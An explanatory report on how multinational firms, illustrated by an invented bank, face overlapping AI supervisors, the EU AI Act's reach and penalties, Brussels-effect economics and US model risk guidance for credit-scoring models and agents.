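# Overlapping supervisors and regulatory arbitrage for AI in multinational firms

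## What does it mean for one company's AI to answer to several supervisors?

A company that builds or uses artificial intelligence in several countries has to satisfy public authorities in each of them, and those authorities do not all want the same thing. They use both regulation, meaning the written rules, and supervision, meaning checking and enforcing those rules by reading a company's documents, questioning its staff, inspecting its systems and ordering changes. Two countries can have almost the same rules while one employs hundreds of examiners and the other a handful.

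Much of the evidence on how companies behave under several supervisors comes from banks. Large banks have answered to several national supervisors for decades, so economists have had time to measure where they put their loans and risks. Banks also use AI, for example to decide who gets credit. Laws written specifically for AI are much newer. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its main duties for credit scoring do not apply yet.

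### Parents, subsidiaries and branches

A multinational is legally a group of companies, even if it looks like a single company to the public. The group consists of a parent company and the companies it owns, each registered in a particular country and with its own contracts and debts. Lawyers call these companies legal entities, and a supervisor's powers usually apply to an entity, regardless of its brand name.

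Banks usually expand abroad through a subsidiary or a branch. The standard definitions come from the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors from the major economies set common rules. Its *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) defines a subsidiary as a legally independent institution wholly or majority owned by a parent bank. A branch is a part of the parent bank in another country and has no separate legal status.

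Fillat, Garetto and Corea-Smith (2020), in *What are the consequences of global banking*, explain what this means for foreign banks in the United States. A subsidiary there raises its own capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), must meet American capital requirements by itself, and may take insured deposits from ordinary savers. A branch has no capital of its own. Its home country counts its assets together with the parent's, and it may take only large, uninsured deposits. A branch can pass money to and from head office freely, while a subsidiary must do so at arm's length, through loans, dividends or new equity. In their data, foreign banks held about $2.19 trillion in 182 US branches and about $1.16 trillion in 47 subsidiaries. In the European debt crisis that began in 2010, the US branches of exposed European banks lost uninsured deposits and cut their lending, while the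 US subsidiaries of exposed banks took in more deposits and lent more.

The home supervisor is the authority in the parent company's country. It carries out consolidated supervision, which covers all of the group's risks, wherever the group books them. A host supervisor is the authority in a country where the group runs a subsidiary or branch, and it oversees that local operation. A subsidiary must meet the host country's requirements even if the home supervisor disagrees with them. Some host countries also set requirements for branches.

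The Basel guidance also covers the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, which raise a similar problem to AI. When head office runs a model for the whole group, the home supervisor will usually lead the approval, and a host supervisor may rely on that work entirely. A host may also refuse the group's method, for instance because its own law does not allow it or because the home supervisor does not supervise the whole group effectively. The Basel Committee acknowledges that the home supervisor may not review the assumptions and parameters that a foreign subsidiary uses, because they hardly matter to the group. They may still matter a good deal to the subsidiary's borrowers. The Committee leaves it to the host to consider them, but expects hosts to run extra tests of their own only in limited or rare cases.

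### An invented bank

Ostrander is an invented bank with a parent company in New York and subsidiaries in Frankfurt, London and Singapore. The New York office built two AI systems that the whole group uses. One is a credit-scoring model, which uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to calculate a number that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The other is an agent, which is software that carries out a series of steps by itself. This one uses a large language model to open the loan file, look up figures in the bank's databases and draft the credit memo that a loan officer reads before deciding on the loan.

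Ostrander's home supervisor is the Federal Reserve. Its host supervisors are the European Central Bank (assuming the Frankfurt subsidiary is big enough for the ECB to supervise it directly), the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority in London, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore. These five authorities all have an interest in the same two pieces of software, as do some authorities outside finance.

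### Where the overlaps come from

Some of this overlap is between countries. The Federal Reserve has reason to examine the scoring model because losses anywhere in the group can reach the parent, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore does too because a Singapore company uses the model's scores to make lending decisions. Either supervisor may want changes, which would have to be made to the same model.

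Overlap also arises inside a single country, when two authorities examine one system for different reasons. A bank supervisor checks whether a credit-scoring model predicts defaults, while a data protection authority checks whether the bank had a lawful basis for using the applicant's data. The EU AI Act adds another role, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally. *Article 74* assigns this role by default to the national financial supervisor when a bank uses a high-risk AI system to provide financial services, though a member state may name a different authority. The Act's "high-risk" category covers listed uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, that carry its heaviest duties short of a ban.

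In Frankfurt the default arrangement still leaves two authorities in place, because the ECB supervises large banks for soundness but does not enforce the AI Act. In a formal opinion, the European Central Bank (2026) noted that models that score people for credit are high-risk under the Act, while the models a bank uses to calculate its capital are not. But EU banking law expects the capital model to play an essential role in approving loans, so the two are closely linked. One authority assesses the capital model and the other the scoring model, most likely at different times, and the ECB warned that the bank may receive "different and potentially conflicting guidance". One can imagine the Act's enforcer objecting to a variable because it disadvantages some group of applicants, while the ECB wants to keep it because it predicts default.

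As of March 2026, the law did not allow the European Central Bank to share its findings with the AI Act's enforcers, so they would have to repeat its investigation. The ECB asked legislators for permission to share them, but conceded that this would not remove the underlying cause of the conflict. These problems were forecasts. The ECB cited no bank that had received contradictory orders, and could hardly have done so before the Act's duties applied.

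A law can also apply to activity outside the state that passed it, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers a company outside the EU in two main cases. In the first, the company is a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name) and sells the system in the EU or puts it into service there. In the second, the company is the provider or the deployer (the Act's word for a professional user) of a system whose output someone uses in the EU, wherever the system runs.

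*Recital 22*, on the European Commission's website, describes the loophole that the output rule is meant to close. A firm in the EU hires a firm abroad and sends it data. The foreign firm runs the AI system on its own machines and returns only the result, so nobody has sold or used the system itself in the EU. Ostrander's Frankfurt subsidiary fits this almost exactly. If it sends applicants' data to New York and gets scores back, the location of the servers does not take the model out of the Act.

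It is unclear how much further the rule goes. The legal scholar Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, separates this outsourcing from "offshoring", where a company abroad uses the system for its own decisions. An example would be someone living in Frankfurt who applies for a loan directly to Ostrander's New York parent, which scores the application in New York. The risk falls on a person in the EU, but Bartylla argues that in most cases this should not determine whether the Act applies. Where other EU law already governs the activity and addresses similar risks, Bartylla would follow the territorial limits of that law instead. EU banking law leaves out relationships that the customer alone initiated with a foreign bank, so on this reading the AI Act would probably leave them out too. This is one scholar's proposal, and Bartylla also calls the Act's rule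 vague. The role of intent is unsettled as well, because the recital refers to output that someone intends to use in the EU, while the article contains no such limit.

### Which of the bank's systems are high-risk?

How much the Act requires of a system it covers depends on the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that scores natural persons for consumer loans or mortgages as high-risk, even if one company runs the system and another uses the score. The category does not include systems that score companies or monitor existing loans for signs of trouble. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary of the draft by the Irish law firm William Fry, a system with a broad purpose counts as high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is on the list of high-risk uses. So if Ostrander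 uses one model to score both people and companies, it has a reason to consider building two, although the Commission would limit the compliance check to the high-risk purpose.

The memo-drafting agent is harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define an agent. The duties depend on the agent's field, its actions and the people whose rights they affect. A finance agent that processes invoices mainly raises data protection questions, while one that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk. The Act also exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. For public benefits, a similar case, the European Commission would exempt a chatbot that gives a case handler facts such as the applicant's age, provided that the handler reviews them, but not one that answers the handler's legal questions about whether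 the applicant qualifies. By analogy, an agent that copies income figures into a memo might escape the high-risk duties, but one that ends the memo with a recommendation probably would not.

Ostrander has some time to work this out. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including those for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The leasing industry association Leaseurope reports that the date these duties apply to stand-alone systems, such as a scoring model, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

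### Stricter rules and incompatible rules

Rules differ only in strictness when a company can satisfy all of them by satisfying the most demanding one. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include logging and human oversight. Ostrander could keep the same logs and have a person review the scores in New York without breaking any American rule that requires less, and the only drawback would be the expense.

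Rules conflict when no single practice satisfies them all. Suppose that Ostrander opens a subsidiary in a country that forbids customers' records from leaving, while the bank's home supervisor expects head office in New York to test the scoring model on records from every country. One central test cannot satisfy both, so the bank has to do something different in that country, such as sending its testers there or building a separate model. In Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), the law student Aryan Sharma describes companies that are starting to set up isolated data environments by region, and writes that they must either accept less accurate models or pay to train in several countries. Sharma does not say how many companies do this.

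Some rules that seem to conflict differ legally only in strictness. Sharma contrasts the EU's approach with China's, which requires companies to control content in advance, and calls the Chinese rules a distinct paradigm. Yet a developer could probably apply Chinese content limits to its chatbot worldwide without breaking the AI Act. It would then have a worse chatbot to sell in Europe, which gives it a commercial reason to make separate versions, much as a real conflict would.

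### Arbitrage, evasion and ordinary moves

Regulatory arbitrage is arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply while its substance stays much the same. Ostrander would be doing this if it kept lending to the same people in Frankfurt but had the New York parent sign the contracts to come under lighter rules. Supervisory arbitrage is moving an activity to where checking is weaker, even if the written rules are alike. All EU countries share the text of the AI Act, but each has its own enforcers, so a bank could place its scoring unit in the country whose enforcer has the smallest staff.

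Evasion breaks the law. Ostrander, for example, would be evading the rules if it told a supervisor that loan officers made decisions the model had actually made. A bank that moves its AI team to Singapore because the engineers it wants live there is making an ordinary choice of location, not engaging in arbitrage, even if the rules there are lighter. In practice, motives are mixed, and a company that moves because of the rules has good reason to cite the engineers instead. An outsider can ask whether the company would have moved if the rules had been the same, and whether the same people still bear the same risk after the move.

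Writers on AI often use the word "arbitrage" more loosely. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. It warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move development to countries with fewer restrictions, but it does not name any that have done so. Such a move would be arbitrage in the narrower sense only if the work stayed much the same.

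Bank supervisors have a practical reason to care about the narrower sense. If two supervisors measure the risk of the same loan differently, a banking group has a reason to book the loan where the measured risk is lower. Avoiding this kind of arbitrage is one of the reasons the Basel Committee gives for host supervisors to accept the methods that a group uses as a whole.

### What a company can do about it

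Faced with rules that differ, Ostrander has four possible responses for its scoring model:

- *Levelling up* is applying the strictest rule to the whole group, including where nobody requires it. Ostrander would keep European-style logs in Singapore too. When companies do this with EU rules, it is part of what scholars call the Brussels effect.
- *Product splitting* is offering different versions, or different safeguards, in different jurisdictions. The European Central Bank has asked legislators to take simple statistical models such as logistic regression out of the high-risk category. If they agreed, Ostrander could run a simple model in Frankfurt and a more complex one everywhere else.
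- *Withdrawal* is not offering a product in a jurisdiction, or delaying it there. Frankfurt's loan officers would go on scoring applicants by hand.
- *Relocation* is moving an activity, a contract or a risk to a legal entity under lighter rules, as when the New York parent signs the Frankfurt loans.

Not all of these options are available in every case. Where rules truly conflict, levelling up fails because there is no strictest rule to apply. The EU's output rule blocks the cheapest relocation, moving the servers and sending back the scores. Ostrander would have to move the lending itself, and even that would work only if Bartylla's reading of the rule, or something like it, is right.

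## When does it pay a company to follow the strictest rule everywhere?

A company that sells in a strict market and a lax one can leave the strict market, sell the compliant product in both, or keep a laxer version for the lax market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) presents these options as a decision tree. Whether the company stays in the strict market depends mostly on how much that market is worth. If it stays, following the strict rule everywhere pays when the added cost of doing so, including sales lost to competitors with laxer products, is lower than the cost of building and maintaining a second version. The cost of complying in the strict market doesn't affect this comparison, because the company pays it either way.

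### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI tool for screening job applications. It earns €1 billion a year in a strict market and €600 million in a lax one (the figures are invented). Complying with the strict market's rule costs €100 million. Applying that rule in the lax market too would lose the company another €40 million, while keeping two versions would cost €60 million.

| Choice | Calculation | What is left |
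|---|---|---|
| Level up | 160 − 10 − 4 | 146 |
| Split the product | 160 − 10 − 6 | 144 |
| Withdraw from the strict market | 60 | 60 |

Levelling up leaves only 2 more than splitting. If the second version cost 2 instead of 6, splitting would leave 148 and be the better choice. A higher compliance cost would not change the order of these two. At a compliance cost of 50, levelling up would leave 106 and splitting 104.

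The compliance cost does affect whether the company should leave the strict market, but it would have to exceed 96 before leaving was more profitable. That threshold is so high because the example ignores ordinary business costs such as salaries and computing. If those took up 80% of revenue, the strict market would bring in only 20 before compliance, and the company would do better to leave once compliance cost more than 16.

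### Bradford's five conditions

The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow EU rules everywhere because it is cheaper to do so. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Its precursor is the "California effect", described by the political scientist David Vogel, in which California's large market and strict environmental and consumer rules led manufacturers to build to its standards for the whole United States.

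*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to spread to companies' operations elsewhere: the jurisdiction has a large market, it has the capacity to regulate, it prefers strict rules, the targets of its rules cannot move away, and companies cannot easily divide their products between markets.

A company has more reason to follow a market's strict rules everywhere when that market is large relative to its sales elsewhere. Bradford's example is an EU directive on recycling cars, which had little effect on American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in the EU, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market. They based this on three rough measures: the EU's share of AI spending (about 20%), the software market (22%) and world GDP (15%). But companies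 differ widely in how much they depend on the EU. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%, so an American company would lose far more by leaving Europe than a Chinese competitor would.

The EU does less well on regulatory capacity, which means having officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that ignore them. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, legislators conceded that late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Weak capacity reduces the Brussels effect by raising the cost of compliance and lowering the risk of punishment for companies that break the rules.

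The rules must also be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect. If the EU is stricter on one point and another country on a second, a company that cannot separate its markets may end up following a combination stricter than either requires. But strictness alone is not enough. China's rules on what a chatbot may say about politics are stricter than Europe's, and American companies have not applied them worldwide. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) attributes this to values, saying that technology companies want customers to associate them with European rules, not Chinese ones. A more commercial version of the same explanation is that a censored chatbot would sell badly elsewhere, so levelling up would cost far more than the 4 in the worked example.

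The fourth condition is that the rule's targets are inelastic, meaning they cannot easily move out of its reach. Consumers mostly stay where they are. Capital is far more mobile, and Bradford expects that an EU tax on financial transactions would send some trading to other financial centres. The chatbot meets this condition because a company that keeps its European users cannot escape the AI Act by moving its head office. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act still applies to foreign sellers after the 2026 amendments.

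Business customers are a little more mobile than consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that strict rules on AI in machinery might lead a manufacturer to build its next factory outside the EU, though they doubt it would move an existing one.

Banks and chatbot makers differ most on this condition. A banking group can book a loan or a derivative in another of its legal entities much more easily than a chatbot company can move its users. Bradford's theory therefore gives a reason to expect banks to relocate more business than companies that sell AI to consumers, and to be somewhat cautious about using data on one to predict the other.

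### Which parts of an AI product can a company split?

The last condition is non-divisibility. Of all the conditions, Bradford thinks this one best explains why some companies follow one rule worldwide and others do not. It comes in three forms.

Legal non-divisibility means that the law itself makes it impossible for a company to comply in some countries but not others. In 2001 the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision ended the deal everywhere.

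Technical non-divisibility means that engineers cannot separate the markets. Bradford's example is Google, which struggled to separate the data it collected in Europe and so changed its practices worldwide. These barriers can disappear as technology improves.

Under economic non-divisibility, a company could make different versions of a product for different markets, but making one is cheaper. Dow Chemical announced that it would make all its products comply with the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold them. At the other extreme, some products and practices are easy to vary by market. Film distributors have long put region codes on DVDs, and multinationals pay different minimum wages in different countries.

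Legal non-divisibility seems rare in AI. A European authority can order a chatbot off the European market while the company goes on selling it in Texas. Technical and economic non-divisibility depend largely on how early in production a rule requires a change. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change near the beginning "early forking" and expect it to favour a single product worldwide.

Genetically modified crops, one of Bradford's cases, show why following the strictest rule everywhere can pay. A farmer who grows modified crops for Americans and unmodified ones for Europeans has to keep the two separate from planting onwards, with different fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some American farmers find this too much trouble and grow only varieties the EU has approved.

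A developer collects data and trains a base model, a large general model that it later adapts to particular uses. What the model learns from the data is spread throughout it and is hard to remove, so if a rule forbids some of the data, the company may have to train a new model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the computing power used to train leading models had been doubling about every six months. A second model also has to be tested separately, and each version learns from fewer users.

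Changes near the end of production are much cheaper to confine to one market:

- *Interface.* A chatbot can tell European users that they are talking to a machine and leave the notice out elsewhere.
- *Features.* Tesla reduced what its Autopilot could do in Europe through a software update and left its cars in other regions unchanged.
- *Filters.* A company can check a chatbot's answers before users see them, and apply a stricter check to European users.
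- *Terms of service.* In 2022 OpenAI's guidelines barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who gets credit, a job or housing. A company could write such a ban for Europe alone.

All of these require the company to know which users are in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, because authorities would probably accept a good-faith check of a user's internet address or app store. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished base model further on a smaller set of examples, falls in between. It costs far less than a new base model, but the company then has two models to test and update.

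Many rules let the company choose whether to comply when it trains the model or when it deploys it. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list data cleaning and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards, and both change the model itself. They also list filters and usage restrictions, which a company could switch on for Europe only.

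The safeguards also have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. If users kept defeating the European filter, the company would have to change the model itself, and it would then have little reason to maintain the old one elsewhere. A rule that prescribes only a result can therefore lead a company to apply the strictest standard everywhere, provided that no cheap measure achieves the result.

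However, early forking does not always favour levelling up. Siegmann and Anderljung discuss a requirement in the draft Act that training data reflect the place where people will use the system. If authorities read this as requiring European data only, a company would have to fork at the beginning, but it would be unlikely to want to sell the European model in Brazil. Both costs in the worked example would be high, and the company would probably split.

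Some duties concern the company's staff and procedures more than the software. A procedure for managing risks or keeping records is mostly a fixed cost, so extending it to another country is cheap. But human oversight takes more people as the number of customers grows. Siegmann and Anderljung compare it to content moderation at Facebook, which by one 2021 estimate employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators. Ostrander, the invented bank, might therefore keep European-style logs in all of its subsidiaries and hire extra reviewers only in Frankfurt. A company can decide requirement by requirement, levelling up on some and splitting on others.

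There is no agreement on how much it costs overall to run separate AI systems for different markets. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that separate AI governance systems may be too complex and legally risky for global companies. It also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by making Europe-only versions of their products.

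### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung used this reasoning to predict the effects of the AI Act two years before it became law. They worked from the European Commission's draft of April 2021, which had no special rules for general-purpose models. They noted that complying might cost up to 17% of the investment in a high-risk system. They tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the Act outside the EU, with separate predictions for different products.

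They were most confident about medical devices. Manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide, and changing it can mean repeating expensive clinical studies. They also thought companies might apply EU rules abroad to hiring and worker-management tools, but they were unsure, because the rules might make the tools less accurate and the traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions. They were even less confident about legal software and systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies. Companies might also apply EU rules abroad to general-purpose models if compliance required fundamental changes to the models, or if business customers demanded it in their contracts.

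They thought a Brussels effect unlikely for some uses of AI, including credit scoring. National lending rules already differ, and few companies check consumers' credit in many countries. Ostrander, which uses one scoring model for four countries, is the kind of lender they thought rare. They also expected little effect on government uses of AI, since governments tend to buy from domestic suppliers.

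They thought the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. They were doubtful about the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Companies could extend this disclosure to other countries as easily as leave it out, so the outcome would depend on whether customers came to see it as a sign of honesty.

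Engler's Brookings article *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted "a limited Brussels Effect", but Engler disagreed with Siegmann and Anderljung less than this suggests. Engler discussed regulated products and worker management as places where EU rules might spread, expected platforms such as LinkedIn to keep one algorithm worldwide, and was more optimistic about chatbot disclosure than they were. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) later judged the effect less apparent for AI than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

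These predictions were about a draft of the Act, so they don't show what companies did once it became law. The method remains more useful than any single prediction because it still tells researchers to look at the stage at which a rule constrains a company and at whether customers elsewhere mind the result.

### What if the company breaks the rule?

Levelling up, splitting and withdrawing are all lawful. But suppose the company with the hiring tool pays 8 to move the tool to a legal entity under lighter rules, and keeps selling in the strict market without complying with the rule there. This relocation is also evasion, because the rule still applies after the move.

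The company saves 10 on compliance and 4 on levelling up, but pays 8 for the move. If nobody catches it, it keeps 160 − 8 = 152, which is 6 more than the 146 it would keep by levelling up. If the fine is 7% of turnover, or 11.2, and the chance of being caught is *p*, the company keeps 152 − 11.2*p* on average. This is more than 146 as long as *p* is below 6 ÷ 11.2, or about 54%.

With a fine of 3%, or 4.8, the company would keep 147.2 even if it were certain to be caught. A company that cared only about this sum would always evade the rule.

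Evasion is less attractive when companies can cheaply offer different versions in different places. If a second version costs 2, the lawful alternative leaves 148, and evasion pays only if the chance of detection is below 36% with the larger fine, or 83% with the smaller one. A regulator who makes it harder to offer different versions, hoping that companies will follow the strictest rule everywhere, may push some of them towards evasion.

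In this example, the company could also save the 8 it would spend on moving by staying where it is and ignoring the rule. Even if it were certain to be fined 7%, it would keep 148.8, which is still more than 146. Moving is more profitable than staying and ignoring the rule only if it cuts the chance of detection by more than 71 percentage points, and with a 3% fine it is never more profitable. A company that pays to move must therefore be getting something else, such as a plausible legal argument that the rule no longer applies.

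Which fine is realistic depends on the breach. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the AI Act's penalty articles as amended in July 2026, gives these maximums:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
| Duties of companies that provide or use high-risk systems, and transparency duties | 3% or €15 million |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million |
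| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and to general-purpose model providers of any size. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies in all other cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers of general-purpose models can be fined only if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The 3% cap also covers fines on these providers for misleading the Commission.

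The 7% cap, which the Brussels Times article cites as a reason to expect companies to level up, covers only prohibited practices, such as social scoring and the newly banned image generators. A hiring tool or Ostrander's scoring model would come under the 3% cap, where evasion pays in the example even if detection is certain. Authorities have to consider what a company gained from its breach when they set a fine, but they cannot go above the cap to recover it. In the example, complying and levelling up would have cost 14, and the largest possible fine is 4.8.

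The caps are far more threatening to a company with other large businesses, because they are based on its total turnover. Nagrath, who writes for an American think tank critical of the Act, points out that Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. A 3% fine could therefore reach about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of its AI revenue. Nagrath considers this unfair to American companies, but it also makes the fines much better at deterring them. If the company in the example earned another 1,000 from unrelated businesses, the 3% cap would rise to 34.8, and evasion would pay only if the chance of being caught were below about 17%.

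The sum leaves out other things that would hold a company back. People whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected might sue. Customers and employees might object, even to lawful splitting. Bradford notes that some companies that could offer a lower standard outside Europe choose not to, because they do not want to tell customers there that their interests count for less. Many managers would also refuse to break the law, whatever the gain.

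In the example, even a 7% fine every year would cost the company less than complying everywhere, which costs 14 a year. The company also pays for the move only once.

An order to take the product off the market matters much more than the fine. If detection also led to an order that cost the company a year's revenue in the strict market, it would lose 100 on top of the fine. Evasion would then pay only if the chance of being caught were below about 5.4% with a 7% fine, or 5.7% with a 3% fine. The size of the fine would make almost no difference, as long as the company believed the authority would give the order.

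## What do banking supervisors in different countries ask about AI?

Ostrander, the invented bank with a New York parent, has a credit-scoring model and an agent that drafts credit memos. American, EU and British authorities all expect a bank to test a scoring model, keep records on it and give customers some account of its decisions. They differ much more over the agent. The main American guidance on models leaves out agents and generative AI (software that produces text, images or code, such as a large language model). The main British guidance probably covers them, and most duties under EU law depend on what the agent is used for.

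### The American guidance on models

American supervisors have dealt with AI mostly through model risk management, a bank's process for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. Their guidance dated from April 2011, and bankers knew it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with a national charter, replaced it with SR 26-2.

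The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Ostrander's scoring model fits this definition, but a sum in a spreadsheet or a fixed rule, such as rejecting every applicant under 18, does not.

The more harm a model could do, the more testing it needs. The agencies tell banks to consider the model's complexity and assumptions, how much business depends on it, and what it is for. If Ostrander used a small model to predict branch visits, Ostrander might only have to list the model and check occasionally that nobody had started using it for something important. A model that helps decide every consumer loan in four countries needs far more testing.

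That work is called validation, and it has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness.* Reviewers examine why the developers chose their data, variables and method. For models that theory does little to explain, the agencies accept other evidence, such as measures of which variables drive the score or a comparison with another model.
- *Outcomes analysis.* Reviewers compare predictions with results. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 of them should have defaulted.
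- *Monitoring.* The bank keeps checking as conditions change, for instance when it starts lending to more self-employed people.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. Reviewers should be expert, objective and influential enough to get the model changed, but the agencies put more weight on the rigour of the review than on which department does it. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

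The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They add in a footnote that they can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could not criticise Ostrander merely for an incomplete list of models, but could act if a badly tested scoring model led it to lend recklessly.

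The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, so the agency's examiners now rely on the general principles.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down a consumer to give the specific main reasons or tell the consumer how to request them. This applies whether a loan officer, a simple formula or a neural network made the decision. A bank that cannot work out why its model rejected someone therefore has a legal problem in the United States too, whatever the status of the model guidance.

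### Why the agent is outside the guidance

The agencies said they excluded generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Bowman (2026), added in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. Bowman also wants supervisory guidance not to hinder banks that adopt these technologies.

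A better argument than novelty is that the guidance suits the agent badly. A reviewer can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but a credit memo has no single correct version. The agent may also write two different memos from the same file, and the company that supplies its language model may update the model without asking Ostrander. Novelty alone is a weak reason because people usually want more guidance on new technology than on old.

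The agencies still expect a bank's ordinary risk management to determine what controls the excluded agent needs. The line between the two kinds of system may also be hard to draw in practice. Suppose Ostrander used a language model to estimate applicants' income from their bank statements, then fed the estimate into the scoring model. The guidance would cover the scoring but not the income estimate, even though a mistake in the estimate would distort the score.

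In April the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. It is unclear whether they have. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request, but it skips one bulletin number from late April and covers only one of the three agencies.

The OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September and extended the comment period in November. Until the agencies finish, a bank that uses an AI company's language model has to work from existing guidance, which Bowman considers vague.

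### What American examiners ask about agents

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework of what its examiners might look at when they examine "super intelligence". The term comes from a recent executive order and is misleading, because the OCC (2026) now uses it for everything it previously called artificial intelligence, including a customer-service chatbot. The OCC used AI to help write the framework, which has sixteen components.

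Its main idea is that a system's risk depends less on its technical sophistication than on what happens if it fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Ostrander's agent seems to be on the safer side, since it only drafts memos. But if loan officers approve whatever it recommends, the agent is in effect making lending decisions, and an examiner would have reason to treat it that way.

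The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the components in more detail. Before it deploys an agent, a bank may document the agent's purpose, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should review its work or shut it off. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. Ostrander's loan officers are, at least formally, in the loop.

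The framework repeatedly uses "may" and "could", and Morrison Foerster notes that it sets no expectations for banks. But a bank that knows which questions examiners are likely to ask will probably prepare answers.

Whether Ostrander gets these questions depends on its American bank's charter. The Federal Reserve supervises the whole group, but OCC examiners visit only if the bank has a national charter. If it has a state charter, state examiners visit instead. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published its own AI questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

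Examiners have also been asking about AI on their own initiative. By June, regulators had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report. Bowman says the Federal Reserve has been talking to banks about AI for nearly a decade, so the change may be that the questions are now routine. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. American supervision of AI is therefore more active than the non-binding guidance suggests.

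### Credit scoring under EU law

The AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system such as the scoring model between the provider and the deployer. For Ostrander, the provider is the New York parent and the deployer is the Frankfurt subsidiary.

New York would have to manage the model's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for errors and bias, write detailed technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It would also have to design the system so that a person can understand its output and override it. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside inspector. Frankfurt would have to assign trained people to oversee the model, keep the logs, tell applicants that it uses the system, and assess beforehand how the model could affect their fundamental rights. The Act also gives rejected applicants the right to an explanation of the score's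 role in the decision.

EU banking law already regulates how banks govern themselves, so a bank that complies with those rules automatically meets most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It can also keep the technical documentation in its existing files.

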